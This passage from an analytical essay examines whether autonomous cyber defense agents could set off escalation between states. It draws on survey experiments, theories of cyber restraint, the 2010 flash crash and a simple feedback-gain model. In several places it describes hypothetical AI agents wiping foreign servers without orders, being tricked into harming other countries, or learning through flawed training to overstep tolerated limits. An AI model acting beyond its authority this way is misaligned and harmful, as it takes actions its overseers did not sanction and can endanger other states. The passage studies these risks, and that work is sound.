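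A response counted as escalation if it answered a cyberattack with armed force, or an insurgent group's attack with action against the state behind the group. By this measure, 40.7 percent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0 percent after an armed attack. But deniable attacks also drew milder responses. When the Iranian army was the attacker, 27 percent of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran. That fell to 7 percent when the attacker was an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, even though 71 percent of the cadets in that condition thought the group had strong ties to Iran. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniability makes escalation more likely but less intense.

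Part of the difference in likelihood comes from the way they counted. An armed attack by the Iranian army is already at the top of the scale, so no response to it can count as escalation, whereas a cyberattack leaves plenty of room above it. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge this and compare the cadets' answers with what random choices from the list would produce. For attacks by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, the comparison looks like this:

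| Type of attack | Escalation if cadets chose at random | Escalation in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 43% | 54% |
| Armed attack | 29% | 9% |

Random choice would produce a gap of 14 percentage points between the two types of attack, but the actual gap was 45, so the list alone does not explain the result. Fixed preferences could explain more of it. A cadet who always wants to send troops after insurgents would count as escalating after a cyberattack and as responding proportionally after an armed attack. But a cyberattack raised the share of cadets who chose a cyber response by 32 percentage points, so not all of them had fixed preferences.

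A third of the cadets still answered a cyberattack with armed force. This fits poorly with the idea of a "firebreak," which holds that conflicts that start in cyberspace tend to stay there. Sukin and Hedgecock list *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) among the research behind that idea. In that study, 2,028 people in several countries watched television news reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks.

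An experiment published in the journal *International Organization* in 2024 appears to show the opposite about deniability. In the experiment, described in the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious*, 954 Americans read that ships resembling Iranian naval vessels had sunk two US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Iran either claimed responsibility or denied involvement. Participants rated four responses (public condemnation, sanctions, air strikes and war), and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The denial lowered the score by about 14 points.

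The effect of a denial depended heavily on the suspect and the evidence. In a second experiment with 477 people, the ships looked Qatari, and a denial lowered the score by about 20 points. In a third, with 492 people, the suspect was again Iran, but the evidence also included satellite images, eyewitnesses and foreign intelligence. The effect shrank to 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Of the three explanations tested, doubt about who was responsible accounted for the largest share of the effect, at 21 percent in the first experiment and 46 percent in the second. Concern for the country's reputation accounted for 18 and 16 percent, and feeling insulted for 6 and 2 percent. These estimates allow for overlap among the explanations.

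The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Sukin and Hedgecock measure whether a response is stronger than the attack, while the tanker experiments measure how strong a response people want. Suppose a deniable attack with a strength of 2 draws a response of 3, and an open attack with a strength of 8 draws a response of 7. The feedback gain is 1.5 in the first case and about 0.9 in the second, so the deniable attack leads to escalation even though it draws a much weaker response. Similarly, in the incident data, most of the responses that were stronger than the attack followed minor operations.

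Minor actions by defense agents might therefore provoke somewhat stronger responses fairly often, though these would still be far from war. The danger is that each round could start at a slightly higher level of force than the last. A single response cannot show whether this would happen, because people may become more careful as the stakes rise, as Sukin and Hedgecock's theory predicts.

### How far the results apply to governments

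None of these studies sampled leaders in a real crisis. The wargame's players came closest in experience, since 56 percent had worked for 15 years or more, although only 15 percent described themselves as cyber experts. Cadets may never make strategic decisions, and Sukin and Hedgecock note that cadets tend to be more hawkish than civilians. But they add that officers in the field may decide on limited retaliation themselves, so future officers' views matter for small incidents.

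Actual officials may be more restrained than these samples. Kreps and Schneider refer to crisis wargames in which US decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with military force. *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that public opinion can still encourage leaders to fight or hold them back. But this requires the public to know about the attack, so surveys of ordinary citizens have little bearing on what happens if an agent wipes a foreign military server and both governments keep quiet.

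The participants' nationality is a bigger gap. Americans made up 71 percent of the wargame's players and almost three-quarters of the participants in Jensen and Valeriano's simulation, and the tanker and infrastructure experiments surveyed only Americans. If a US defense agent disabled a server in China, Russia or Iran, officials there would decide how to respond. Americans' answers are a poor guide to what those officials would fear, especially if their government already suspected the United States of preparing an attack.

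The imaginary attacks, which involved thousands of deaths, sunken tankers, military casualties or an invasion, were also far more serious than most of what a defense agent would do. An agent that deletes malware from a hijacked router would probably cause much less anger, if anyone noticed. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how people would respond to a rare, disastrous mistake than to routine activity.

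These studies also provide little evidence about the effects of speed. The wargame took about three hours for two crises. Teams faced no live opponent, and their decisions in the first crisis did not affect the second. Players could argue with their teammates, and sometimes overruled one who wanted to use nuclear weapons. This check would disappear if software chose the response, and a shorter deadline might weaken it even among people.

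### Incidents caused by machines

The attackers in these scenarios were states, armed groups or individuals. The tanker questionnaire, for example, included a claim of responsibility or a flat denial, but not the possibility of a malfunction. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) observed in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* that relatively little research had explored whether and how AI affects military decisions. How people would react to harm that a defense agent caused on its own must therefore be inferred from other cases.

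The insurgent group sponsored by Iran is the nearest comparison to an autonomous defense agent, because a sponsor does not fully control such a group, just as a military does not choose each of an agent's actions. Most cadets who read about a proxy wanted to punish the proxy and spare the sponsor, so people might also be more lenient toward a state whose software had acted without orders. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an insurgent group has its own fighters who can be targeted separately, whereas a defense agent belongs to the state that runs it, so a government that wanted to retaliate could only target that state.

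In the tanker experiments, participants wanted a milder response when the suspected state denied the attack than when it claimed responsibility. A government whose agent had damaged a foreign network might therefore conclude that it should keep quiet, which would prevent it from explaining the mistake. That conclusion could be wrong, because the admission in the experiment was a claim of responsibility for a deliberate attack. An apology for a software error, with an offer to repair the damage, might calm people more than a denial does.

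The victim's response would depend largely on whether it believed that the agent had acted without orders. Sukin and Hedgecock note that scholars already worry about states using military AI to shift the blame for aggression. If some governments falsely blamed their software, others would find it harder to convince anyone that a real accident had occurred. A direct test would keep the damage the same and tell some participants that an officer had ordered the action and others that an agent had taken it alone. It would also vary whether the responsible state denied the action, admitted it or offered proof of the error.

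## Why states have held back, and whether the reasons survive automation

Governments have mostly absorbed cyberattacks or answered them in kind, and most people in the experiments also chose limited responses. How far premise 4 applies to autonomous agents depends on why they were cautious, which these findings don't explain. If states hold back because a sophisticated operation takes experts months to prepare, software that does the same work in days will weaken that restraint. Faster software will change much less if states hold back because nobody wants a war.

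### Restraint from secrecy and limited effects

Valeriano, Jensen and Maness explain the calm record by restraint, as do Erica and Shawn Lonergan. Their explanations overlap and can be combined into one argument:

1. A cyber operation usually does limited damage, and its effects are hard to predict.
2. A powerful operation takes a long time to prepare, so it may not be ready when a crisis begins.
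3. Using it alerts the victim, who can then close the hole, and the attacker loses access that was valuable for spying.
4. Because operations are often secret and rarely kill anyone, the victim can respond quietly or ignore them, and few military responses would seem proportionate.
5. A strong response is therefore seldom available and seldom worth its cost.

These scholars give different premises the most weight. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis summarize the debate in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*. By their account, the Lonergans emphasize the tools themselves, which are uncertain, slow to prepare and easily wasted. Valeriano and Jensen put more weight on how leaders use the tools to send a signal or step back from a crisis without moving troops. Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, regards cyber competition as mainly an intelligence contest,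 which has different rules from a military one.

This difference in emphasis is central to the question of autonomous agents. Better technology could remove the limits that the Lonergans describe, but it would not directly change a leader's wish to avoid a war or states' custom of tolerating a good deal of spying.

### Limits that emerge from constant contact

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed cyber persistence theory, which gives a different explanation for the same record. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, describe the theory before criticizing it. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

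1. Computer networks connect states at all times, so their cyber forces are in constant contact.
2. A state that waits to be attacked, or relies on threats of retaliation, loses ground. It has to keep the initiative through continuous operations.
3. Rivals still share an interest in keeping the contest below the level of armed conflict.
4. Repeated moves and countermoves teach each side what the other will tolerate.
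5. Rivals therefore arrive at tacit limits, and further contact makes the limits clearer.

The two explanations lead to nearly opposite advice. If states hold back because their tools are weak and access is hard to gain, a government should worry about anything that makes operations easier and more powerful. But if continuous contact between states is what prevents escalation, an agent that enters an adversary's network to stop an attack may help maintain restraint.

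Fischerkeller himself restricts the claim to ordinary competition. *Assumptions and hypotheticals*, compiled by Gambrill and Schroeder in 2022 for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, collects expert views on cyber conflict. In it, Fischerkeller contrasted day-to-day competition with a crisis, using the example of NotPetya, Russian malware that spread far beyond Ukraine in 2017 and did billions of dollars of damage. NATO's cyber defense center judged that a state was probably responsible but did not name Russia, and called for an international investigation. Fischerkeller expected NATO to be more inclined to invoke its mutual defense clause if similar damage occurred during a crisis with Russia.

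### Four mechanisms for different situations

Healey and Jervis build their theory of situational cyber stability around this dependence on circumstances. They call a system stable if a push in one direction sets off forces that push it back. In their view, whether cyber operations have that effect depends on relations between the states involved. They describe four mechanisms.

**Pressure Release** operates when relations are fairly calm or all sides want to limit a conflict. Cyber operations then let leaders act without killing anyone. In September 2020, for example, the *New York Times* reported that Iran's supreme leader had blocked any large, direct retaliation against the United States and was allowing only cyber activity.

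**Spark** means that cyber competition itself causes a crisis. States compete harder over networks as their economies come to depend on them, until one operation goes too far through recklessness or miscalculation. To show that this competition is growing, Healey and Jervis note that the US military's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. Operations that once seemed risky had become routine. Growth in computer use could explain much of this trend, but they argue that states also became bolder with old techniques. Foreign hackers spied on both US presidential campaigns in 2008, but in 2016 Russia stole emails and released them to influence the election. This is good evidence of growing boldness, but weaker evidence that each operation provoked the next.

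In **Pull Out the Big Guns**, a crisis that begins outside cyberspace, perhaps over a disputed border, leads states to hack more aggressively. Much of the Lonergans' explanation for restraint is then weaker, because a government that expects war will accept a tool with uncertain effects and care less about losing access for spying.

According to the Escalation Inversion, the same features that make cyber operations calming in ordinary times make them dangerous in an acute crisis. An attack that is reversible and kills nobody can look like a low-risk way to start a conflict. Commanders also feel pressure to use secret access to an enemy's network while they can, because a software update may remove it. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to begin a military conflict with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous." This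 is dangerous even if the attack would fail, because leaders only have to believe that it will work.

In the survey, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for an equally deadly air strike. Healey and Jervis also see this as a warning, because a rival who knew of this reluctance might gamble on a large cyberattack. The nuclear wargame supports the theory more than the historical record does, since most teams that could break into the neighbor's nuclear command network did so once war had begun.

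### The dispute over persistent engagement

Healey and Snyder criticize persistent engagement, the US practice associated with cyber persistence theory. They accept that disrupting adversaries may be sound military practice, but doubt that it leads to stability. Eight years after Cyber Command adopted the approach, they see no obvious reduction in malicious activity by other states. The commanders' statements to Congress list dozens of activities but no case in which an adversary was persuaded to back down. Chinese theft of trade secrets showed one of the steepest declines Healey and Snyder know of, and that decline followed sustained political pressure from the Obama administration rather than a military operation.

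They also doubt that rivals can learn limits from each other's actions. The nearest model for such learning is tit-for-tat, the strategy that won a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in 1980. A player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. But both players must agree on which moves count as cooperation. According to US intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he believed that the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records. On that account, Americans saw the interference as a first attack when Putin considered it a response to one.

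A government may also send several messages at once. The US military might let a Chinese intrusion pass as ordinary spying while the Justice Department indicts the hackers and another military unit breaks into Chinese infrastructure to prepare for war. Officials in Beijing would struggle to infer a single American limit from these actions.

Restraint depends largely on what the rivals want. In what Healey and Snyder call balanced competition, neither side expects or seeks overall supremacy, so each may decide for its own reasons that escalation isn't worthwhile. In a competition for dominance, each side holds back for now but hopes to gain a decisive advantage. Because losing would have serious consequences, both may take greater risks before giving way. Healey and Snyder think cyber persistence theory assumes something close to balanced competition, while American leaders increasingly talk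 of dominance.

The theory's defenders can best reply that this criticism relies on the wrong measure. Chesney, Shires and Smeets (2023), in *Cyberspace and Instability*, point out that governments use "stability" for different goals, from avoiding escalation between great powers to keeping a regime in office. Cyber persistence theory mainly predicts that the contest will stay within limits, and a contest can be intense without exceeding them. Attacks might have grown even faster without persistent engagement. Healey and Snyder concede that the theory describes the past few years of cyber conflict well and that some successes may be secret. They also accept that, in principle, prudence on one or both sides could limit even a competition for dominance.

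This reply answers the charge that persistent engagement has visibly failed, but it does less to show that the practice created the limits on cyber conflict. Healey had already observed in 2013, five years before Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, that states stayed well below full-scale cyber warfare. Cyber Command also promised in its 2018 vision that pressure would lead adversaries to reduce their attacks, so it is fair to judge the policy by the number of attacks, even if that number is a poor test of the theory. If each side's prudence is enough to limit the conflict, the evidence for tacit bargaining is weaker.

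### What automation does to each cause

Each cause of restraint rests mainly on the technology, on political interests or on human work and judgment. That gives a rough guide to how well it will survive automation:

| Cause of restraint | Rests mainly on | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Technology | Mostly survives, but more operations mean more discoveries |
| Limited and uncertain effects | Technology | Survives for single operations, less so for large numbers of them |
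| Intelligence value of access | Technology and political interests | Could weaken or grow |
| Long preparation | Technology and human work | Weakens |
| Scarce skilled labor | Human work | Weakens |
| Wish to avoid war | Political interests | Survives, but cannot prevent every accident |
| Breathing space in a crisis | Human deliberation | Shrinks if software responds first |
| Judgment about each operation | Human deliberation | Disappears unless people or reliable software supply it |

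The broadest study of these questions is *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* by Andrew Lohn of CSET (2025). Lohn examined how AI might change each of 18 arguments about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict, at several levels of progress from the AI of the time to systems that exceed human experts. He found no single answer to whether AI favors offense or defense, and he calls his judgments preliminary. He wrote mostly about attacking agents, but his points also apply to a defense agent that breaks into a foreign server, because it needs many of the same skills.

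#### Secrecy, limited effects and access

Secrecy should survive fairly well. An agent can work as quietly as a person, and a victim that learns of an intrusion privately can still choose to say nothing. A larger number of operations would threaten secrecy more than the use of software itself. Lohn observes that more attempts give defenders more chances to discover the attackers and trace their infrastructure. A government might quietly ignore one foreign agent in its networks, but that would be harder if companies and journalists kept finding others.

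Physical limits on damage will also remain. Many industrial plants have mechanical safeguards, such as pressure relief valves, that software cannot override. Lohn adds that defenders can keep especially risky systems offline. But replacing human operators with AI would remove people who can now keep a system running by hand during an attack.

Uncertainty about effects is less likely to survive automation as a reason for restraint. A commander who cannot rely on one attack to work may be able to rely on at least one of a hundred succeeding. Lohn expects that launching more attacks will make success more certain but also increase the risk of excessive or misdirected damage. He also raises the possibility that many attacks could together provoke a military response, even if none is bolder than today's. A rule limiting the damage from each action would not prevent this, because a defense agent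 could obey the rule each time it disabled a server and still provoke a rival state through the combined effect.

AI could make access to a network either less or more valuable. If AI finds new ways in quickly, a spy agency loses less when a defender discovers one of them, so it has less reason to hold back. But defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses, which could make access scarcer and shorter-lived. States would then be more reluctant to waste it in quiet times and more eager to use it in a crisis before it disappeared. The second possibility would strengthen both Pressure Release and the Escalation Inversion.

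#### Preparation time and skilled labor

The need for long preparation is a weaker safeguard once agents can study a target, find its vulnerabilities and write the attack code. Lohn suggests that if an intrusion took days or weeks instead of months, cyberattacks that are now too slow to support a short ground invasion could become practical. He cautions that a campaign moves only as fast as its slowest stage. Creating credible accounts or deniable servers, for example, might still take time even if AI wrote the code in minutes.

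Faster preparation could also be stabilizing. States now plant software in one another's infrastructure years in advance, partly to be ready for war. A state that could gain access on demand would have less need to plant anything early, and Lohn expects it would feel less pressure in a crisis to use a capability before losing it. Some risk would remain, because states would still break into networks to spy, and a victim could mistake the spying for preparation for an attack, as Blue might in Lin's example.

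The shortage of skilled people is easing too. Kraprayoon and Ee cite research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which found that Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine became much less sophisticated within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as Russia used up the resources it had prepared and its operators turned to cruder methods. Agents would ease that constraint. Kraprayoon and Ee report that leading AI models scored near zero on expert-level hacking challenges from the security firm Irregular until mid-2025, and reached 60 percent by late that year.

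Scarcity has probably also encouraged restraint. A team that can run only a few difficult operations has to discuss which are worth the effort, and someone can object that one is too provocative. When an additional operation takes almost no effort, the team has less reason to hold that discussion. A military defending its networks could then come to treat a counterattack on a foreign server as a standard response instead of an unusual project.

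#### The wish to avoid war

Political interest is the reason for restraint most likely to survive automation. Kraprayoon and Ee study "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", which could carry out a campaign that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months. They do not expect such agents to change the basic calculation that has kept states from serious escalation. A war would be just as damaging if software had helped to start it. Lohn adds that AI could make it easier to retaliate in cyberspace, which might keep more conflicts there by giving leaders an attractive alternative to force.

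Although a wish to avoid war can keep leaders from deliberately starting one, it cannot stop an agent from disabling the wrong machine. It helps afterward if leaders learn what happened and have time to decide that the incident isn't worth a fight. Kraprayoon and Ee worry mainly about cases where leaders lack that knowledge or time. Agents would allow more frequent attacks on military systems, and their failures are less well understood than those of ordinary cyber tools. If an agent spread into a network connected to nuclear command, or merely seemed to have targeted it, a crisis could begin before anyone had clarified the intent.

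An increase in the number of operations can also outweigh an improvement in the safety of each one. Suppose human operators carry out 1,000 operations, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of crossing a rival's threshold. The chance that at least one crosses it is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 10 percent. If agents halve the chance for each operation but carry out 10,000 of them, the chance of at least one crossing rises to about 39 percent. These figures are invented, but Lohn likewise argues that the overall risk of escalation could rise even if AI made every individual attack less likely to escalate.

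#### Breathing space and human judgment

In the exchange that Gambrill and Schroeder published, Erica Lonergan wrote that cyber operations may help calm crises because they lack physical violence and are ambiguous and deniable, which gives a crisis "breathing room" to end short of war. Ambiguity helps only if someone uses the time it provides. An official can wait for more evidence, telephone a counterpart or choose to ignore a doubtful incident. An agent that must respond within seconds may treat the same doubt as a reason to act.

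National leaders will probably still have some of this time. Lohn expects people to stay involved in strategic decisions and their disagreements to slow those decisions, even if AI does the analysis quickly. An agent that blocks addresses is therefore unlikely to rush a cabinet into war by itself. The greater danger is that agents will have taken several actions abroad before the cabinet meets, leaving its members to deal with a dispute they did not start.

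Human judgment about individual operations is harder to replace. Human operators can delay an operation because of a summit meeting or choose a target with fewer civilian users. Lohn doubts that AI can predict human reactions reliably enough to make such choices, especially if developers train it mostly on material from the attacker's own culture. That doubt may not last, since he also thinks well-trained AI might identify a rival's red lines that human planners would miss.

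Lohn expects more accidents if commanders delegate decisions to agents because they are faster or more numerous than people, rather than because they are reliable. Speed and a shortage of staff are the arguments that Kott and others make for autonomous defense. A defense agent could stop essential programs, disconnect systems or wipe machines by mistake, and Lohn warns that an attacker might trick it into doing so. If the agent had authority to act abroad, the attacker could trick it into harming another country.

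### Whether agents could learn or signal limits

Cyber persistence theory offers one hopeful possibility. If rivals learn limits through repeated contact, agents that have more contact might learn them faster.

An agent would need clear feedback to learn what other states will tolerate, and states rarely give it. Most operations in the main dataset drew no recorded cyber response. The victim could have tolerated the operation, never discovered it, or complained through diplomats. A training program that counted every such case as a success would teach the agent that bolder actions were safe. The agent might then continue until it met a serious response, which the training was supposed to prevent. Healey and Snyder describe the rival states in the theory as finding the limits by overstepping them, and software could do that many times before anyone noticed.

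Simulation would avoid real casualties, but the simulated rival would have only the limits its designers gave it. An agent built on a language model could also read treaties, speeches and the history of past disputes. This would help it learn the limits that governments have stated publicly, but would help less with tacit ones, which governments may have kept vague on purpose. Explicit rules are easier for software to follow. Kraprayoon and Ee recommend that states promise not to use highly autonomous agents against nuclear command and communications systems, and affirm that existing norms against attacks on critical infrastructure and civilian targets apply to such agents.

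Agents might be better at signaling limits than at learning them. Lohn suggests that a government that captured a foreign agent could run it in an isolated test environment to see when it would do damage. This might show what the agent would choose to do, as well as what it can do, which is all that testing ordinary malware shows. A defense agent that consistently deleted malware in such tests but never touched neighboring systems could reassure a rival. But the test loses most of its value if the owner can send the agent new instructions, which Lohn expects to be the usual case.

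He also imagines rivals using similar AI models as advisers. Each could ask its own model how the other was likely to react, which might prevent some misunderstandings. It could also encourage both sides to come as close as possible to provoking retaliation, where a small error would matter most.

Consistency could still be useful, because if an agent always responded to the same kind of intrusion in the same way, a rival could learn the pattern more easily than the habits of a changing group of officials. But the rival would have to know that it was dealing with an agent and that the agent's behavior reflected government policy. If the agent disabled one server and left a similar one alone, the rival could not tell whether the cause was a deliberate limit, a mistake or a software update.

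## Whether faster responses make escalation more likely

Faster responses let two states respond to each other more times before anyone intervenes, but those responses are not necessarily stronger. If each response is weaker than the last, the exchange dies out at any speed, but if the responses grow stronger, a fast exchange may do serious harm before officials know it has begun. Premise 5, that the exchange will outrun human intervention, therefore depends on the strength of the responses as well as their timing.

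### The flash-war argument

A "flash war" is a conflict that machines escalate too quickly for people to control. The name comes from the flash crash, a sudden collapse of stock prices. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave an early warning of the danger in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). Militaries want autonomous drones, missiles and cyberweapons because faster reactions win battles. Traders wanted faster programs for a similar reason, and their markets began to have flash crashes. Regulators manage these with circuit breakers, which stop trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no equivalent.

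Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that militaries might accept this risk because even one that values human judgment may give it up if a rival's machines make decisions faster, including bad ones. The two sides' machines would then react to each other in ways that neither side could test beforehand. Scharre expects large battles to take several decades to reach such speeds, partly because missiles and troops take time to move. He expects cyberspace to get there much sooner, and notes that Russian cyberattacks have sometimes taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds.

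In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) considers how speed could affect nuclear decisions. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours might plan to launch its nuclear weapons at the first warning of an attack, or let lower-level commanders launch them. People in a hurry also rely more on intuition than on careful reasoning. Horowitz gives equal space to reasons for doubting these dangers and says there is too little evidence to settle the matter.

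### The crash of May 6, 2010

The usual model for a flash war is the crash of May 6, 2010, which the two US market regulators investigated. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces much of their summary. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-minis, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The sale was for 75,000 contracts.

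The company used a program that aimed to make its sales 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the first 75,000 contracts sold in about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual orders with programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell in a fraction of a second, probably bought the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than a few thousand at once, so they soon started selling too. Their trades added to the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this loop as the cause of the crash.

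Between 2:41 and 2:44, the E-mini's price fell by about 3 percent. Few other buyers were left, so the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, while the price fell another 1.7 percent.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard acts when a cascade of orders would otherwise move the price too far. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. It then set a new starting price by auction. Selling pressure had eased somewhat and more buyers had appeared, so the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, but by then the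 market could absorb its orders.

A second crisis hit individual stocks. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move, and many paused at the same time. With so few firms left in the market, some orders went through at prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000 a share. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

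CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed the program's importance, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 percent of that day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was running. But much of that volume came from firms trading the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors other than these firms sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, and the program alone sold about 35,000. Its sales were large enough to account for the whole imbalance, although they might have done little harm on a calmer day.

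### Where the comparison with war holds and where it fails

The 2010 flash crash shows that programs can cause a crisis together even if none malfunctions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed, so testing each program separately might have revealed nothing wrong. Two defense agents could pose the same problem, and it would be harder to detect because rival militaries will not let each other test their software.

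The fund's program also relied on a misleading signal, treating high trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales when buyers were disappearing. A defense agent could make a similar mistake if it used the amount of hostile traffic to measure how serious an attack was. If its own countermeasures led the rival's agent to send more traffic, the first agent would rate the attack as more serious and respond more forcefully.

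The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law draws the same parallel between trading programs and military AI, and suggests circuit breakers for military AI. The comparison is weakest on this point. The Chicago exchange could stop everyone's trades because they all passed through its computers, but the networks of two rival states have no common operator that could do the same.

A partial halt did not work well even in the stock market. According to CME Group, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, but their prices kept falling as orders moved to other exchanges. Regulators then adopted a rule for all US markets. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes it as a five-minute halt in trading any stock whose price moves 10 percent within five minutes. A state that paused its agents alone would resemble the New York exchange,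 and it might also leave its own network exposed.

The five-second halt may have worked because no new fact about the economy justified such a steep fall. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought such a short pause might not be enough if major news were moving prices. A pause between two states might likewise end a clash caused only by their software, but not a real quarrel between the governments. A government also cannot cancel an attack the way an exchange can cancel a trade. It may be able to restore its data from a backup, but it cannot take back stolen secrets or undo an injury.

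Trading programs also interact constantly, because they trade with one another and react to the same prices, but defense agents don't have to interact at all. An agent that isolates an infected computer on its own network gives the rival's agents no new attack to respond to. A flash war in cyberspace would require both states to let their agents act on each other's systems, or on systems that the other state cares about.

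### Feedback gain and feedback lag

Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, use control theory, the study of how systems respond to disturbances, to analyze cyber escalation. An amplifier increases the effect of a disturbance, and a dampener reduces it. Secrecy can be an amplifier, for example, because a state may see an attack as unprovoked when only a few of its officials know about the secret operation that provoked it. Fear of retaliation can be a dampener.

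Feedback gain measures whether the forces that amplify conflict are stronger than those that dampen it. Healey and Singh apply it to the whole system of states and networks, not only to a single response. They suggest that the gain has been high within cyberspace, where conflict has steadily intensified, but low between cyberspace and the wider world, where hacking has not led to war.

Healey and Singh argue that longer lags between an act and the response make a cyber conflict more likely to turn into war, as do larger gains. This seems to contradict the flash-war argument that the danger comes from lags that are too short.

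The two claims apply to different kinds of feedback. A long lag does harm when someone is trying to correct a problem. Suppose a shower is 10 degrees too cold and the water takes three minutes to get from the tap to the bather. Each minute, he turns the tap just enough to correct the temperature he feels. The first turn is enough, and without the lag he would stop there, but he repeats it twice before he feels any change. After five minutes the water is 20 degrees too hot. He then overcorrects, and after nine minutes it is 30 degrees too cold.

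Governments can take months to discover an intrusion and decide who was responsible. By the time they retaliate, the rival may have stopped the operation or forgotten about it, and may mistake the response for a new attack. Healey and Singh note that a state might be surprised when a rival reacts to something that happened long before and that the state never considered escalatory.

Faster responses are harmful when each response is stronger than the act that prompted it, because the exchange reaches a dangerous level sooner and people have less time to stop it. Faster decisions could also make each response stronger, because they remove the stage at which an official might choose a milder response or none.

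The delay before a response has several parts, and shortening them can have opposite effects. Detecting an intrusion sooner usually helps, because the defender can then act on current information. Giving people less time to work out who was responsible and decide whether to strike back is riskier.

### An illustrative model of repeated exchanges

A simple model separates the effects of gain and lag. Its numbers are invented and do not estimate the behavior of any real state.

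Suppose states A and B take turns responding to each other. A's responses are *a* times as strong as the acts they answer, and B's are *b* times as strong. One full exchange, with a response from each side, multiplies the intensity of the conflict by *a* × *b*. If the conflict starts at intensity I₀, its intensity after *n* exchanges is:

I₀ × (*a* × *b*)ⁿ

The conflict grows if *a* × *b* is more than 1 and shrinks if it is less. The lag is not part of this formula, so it affects only how long the *n* exchanges take.

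| A's gain | B's gain | Effect of one full exchange | Intensity after 13 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | × 1.21 | 11.9 times the original |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | × 0.99 | 88% of the original |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | × 0.81 | 6% of the original |
| 1.1 | 0 | × 0 | Zero |

If each side responds with 1.1 times the intensity it received, the conflict passes ten times its original intensity at the 13th exchange. This takes 26 months at two months per exchange, about the pace of Albania's dispute with Iran in 2022, and 13 minutes at one minute per exchange.

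Now suppose officials need 30 minutes to notice the conflict and stop it. In the slow conflict, they can step in before the first exchange is over, but in the fast one, 30 exchanges have taken place by then, and the formula gives an intensity about 300 times the original. No real conflict would follow the formula that far, but a small difference in gain matters much more when people are slow compared with the machines.

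If each state responds with 0.9 times the intensity of the other's last action, the conflict dies out at any speed, and faster responses only end it sooner. Restraint by one state can also be enough. If A responds at 1.1 times and B at 0.9 times, the intensity falls by 1 percent with each pair of responses, even though A escalates every time.

In the last row of the table, B's agents may act only inside their own network. They can block A's attack but send nothing back across the border, so their gain is zero and the automated exchange ends. B's officials may still decide to retaliate, at a human pace. The gain is exactly zero only if the agents' actions have no outside effects. An agent that blocks a foreign cloud company's addresses acts inside its own network but may still cause trouble abroad.

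The model's most doubtful assumption is that the gain is constant. In the incident data, about 11 percent of operations drew a stronger cyber response. If every response had that same chance of being stronger, independently of the others, about 1.2 percent of operations would lead to two stronger responses in a row, and about 0.1 percent would lead to three. Stronger responses were also much rarer after serious operations, so the gain may fall as a conflict grows.

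How forcefully an agent responds relative to an attack would depend on its instructions and training. If it were instructed to answer every attack with slightly more force, it would do so every time, and a long run of stronger responses would no longer depend on chance. If its instructions set a low maximum for any response, the exchange would stop growing at that level. Faster responses make it more important to get the instructions and training right.

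### What could stop a fast exchange

In a fast exchange, both sides may run out of usable responses before the exchange becomes very destructive. Powerful cyber operations usually take long preparation, so an agent can respond within a minute only if someone has already found a way into the target and prepared an operation there, or if the agent can do this work very quickly itself. In the model, each side would need 13 usable responses of growing strength for the intensity to increase tenfold. If each had only three, the exchange would stop at less than twice its original intensity.

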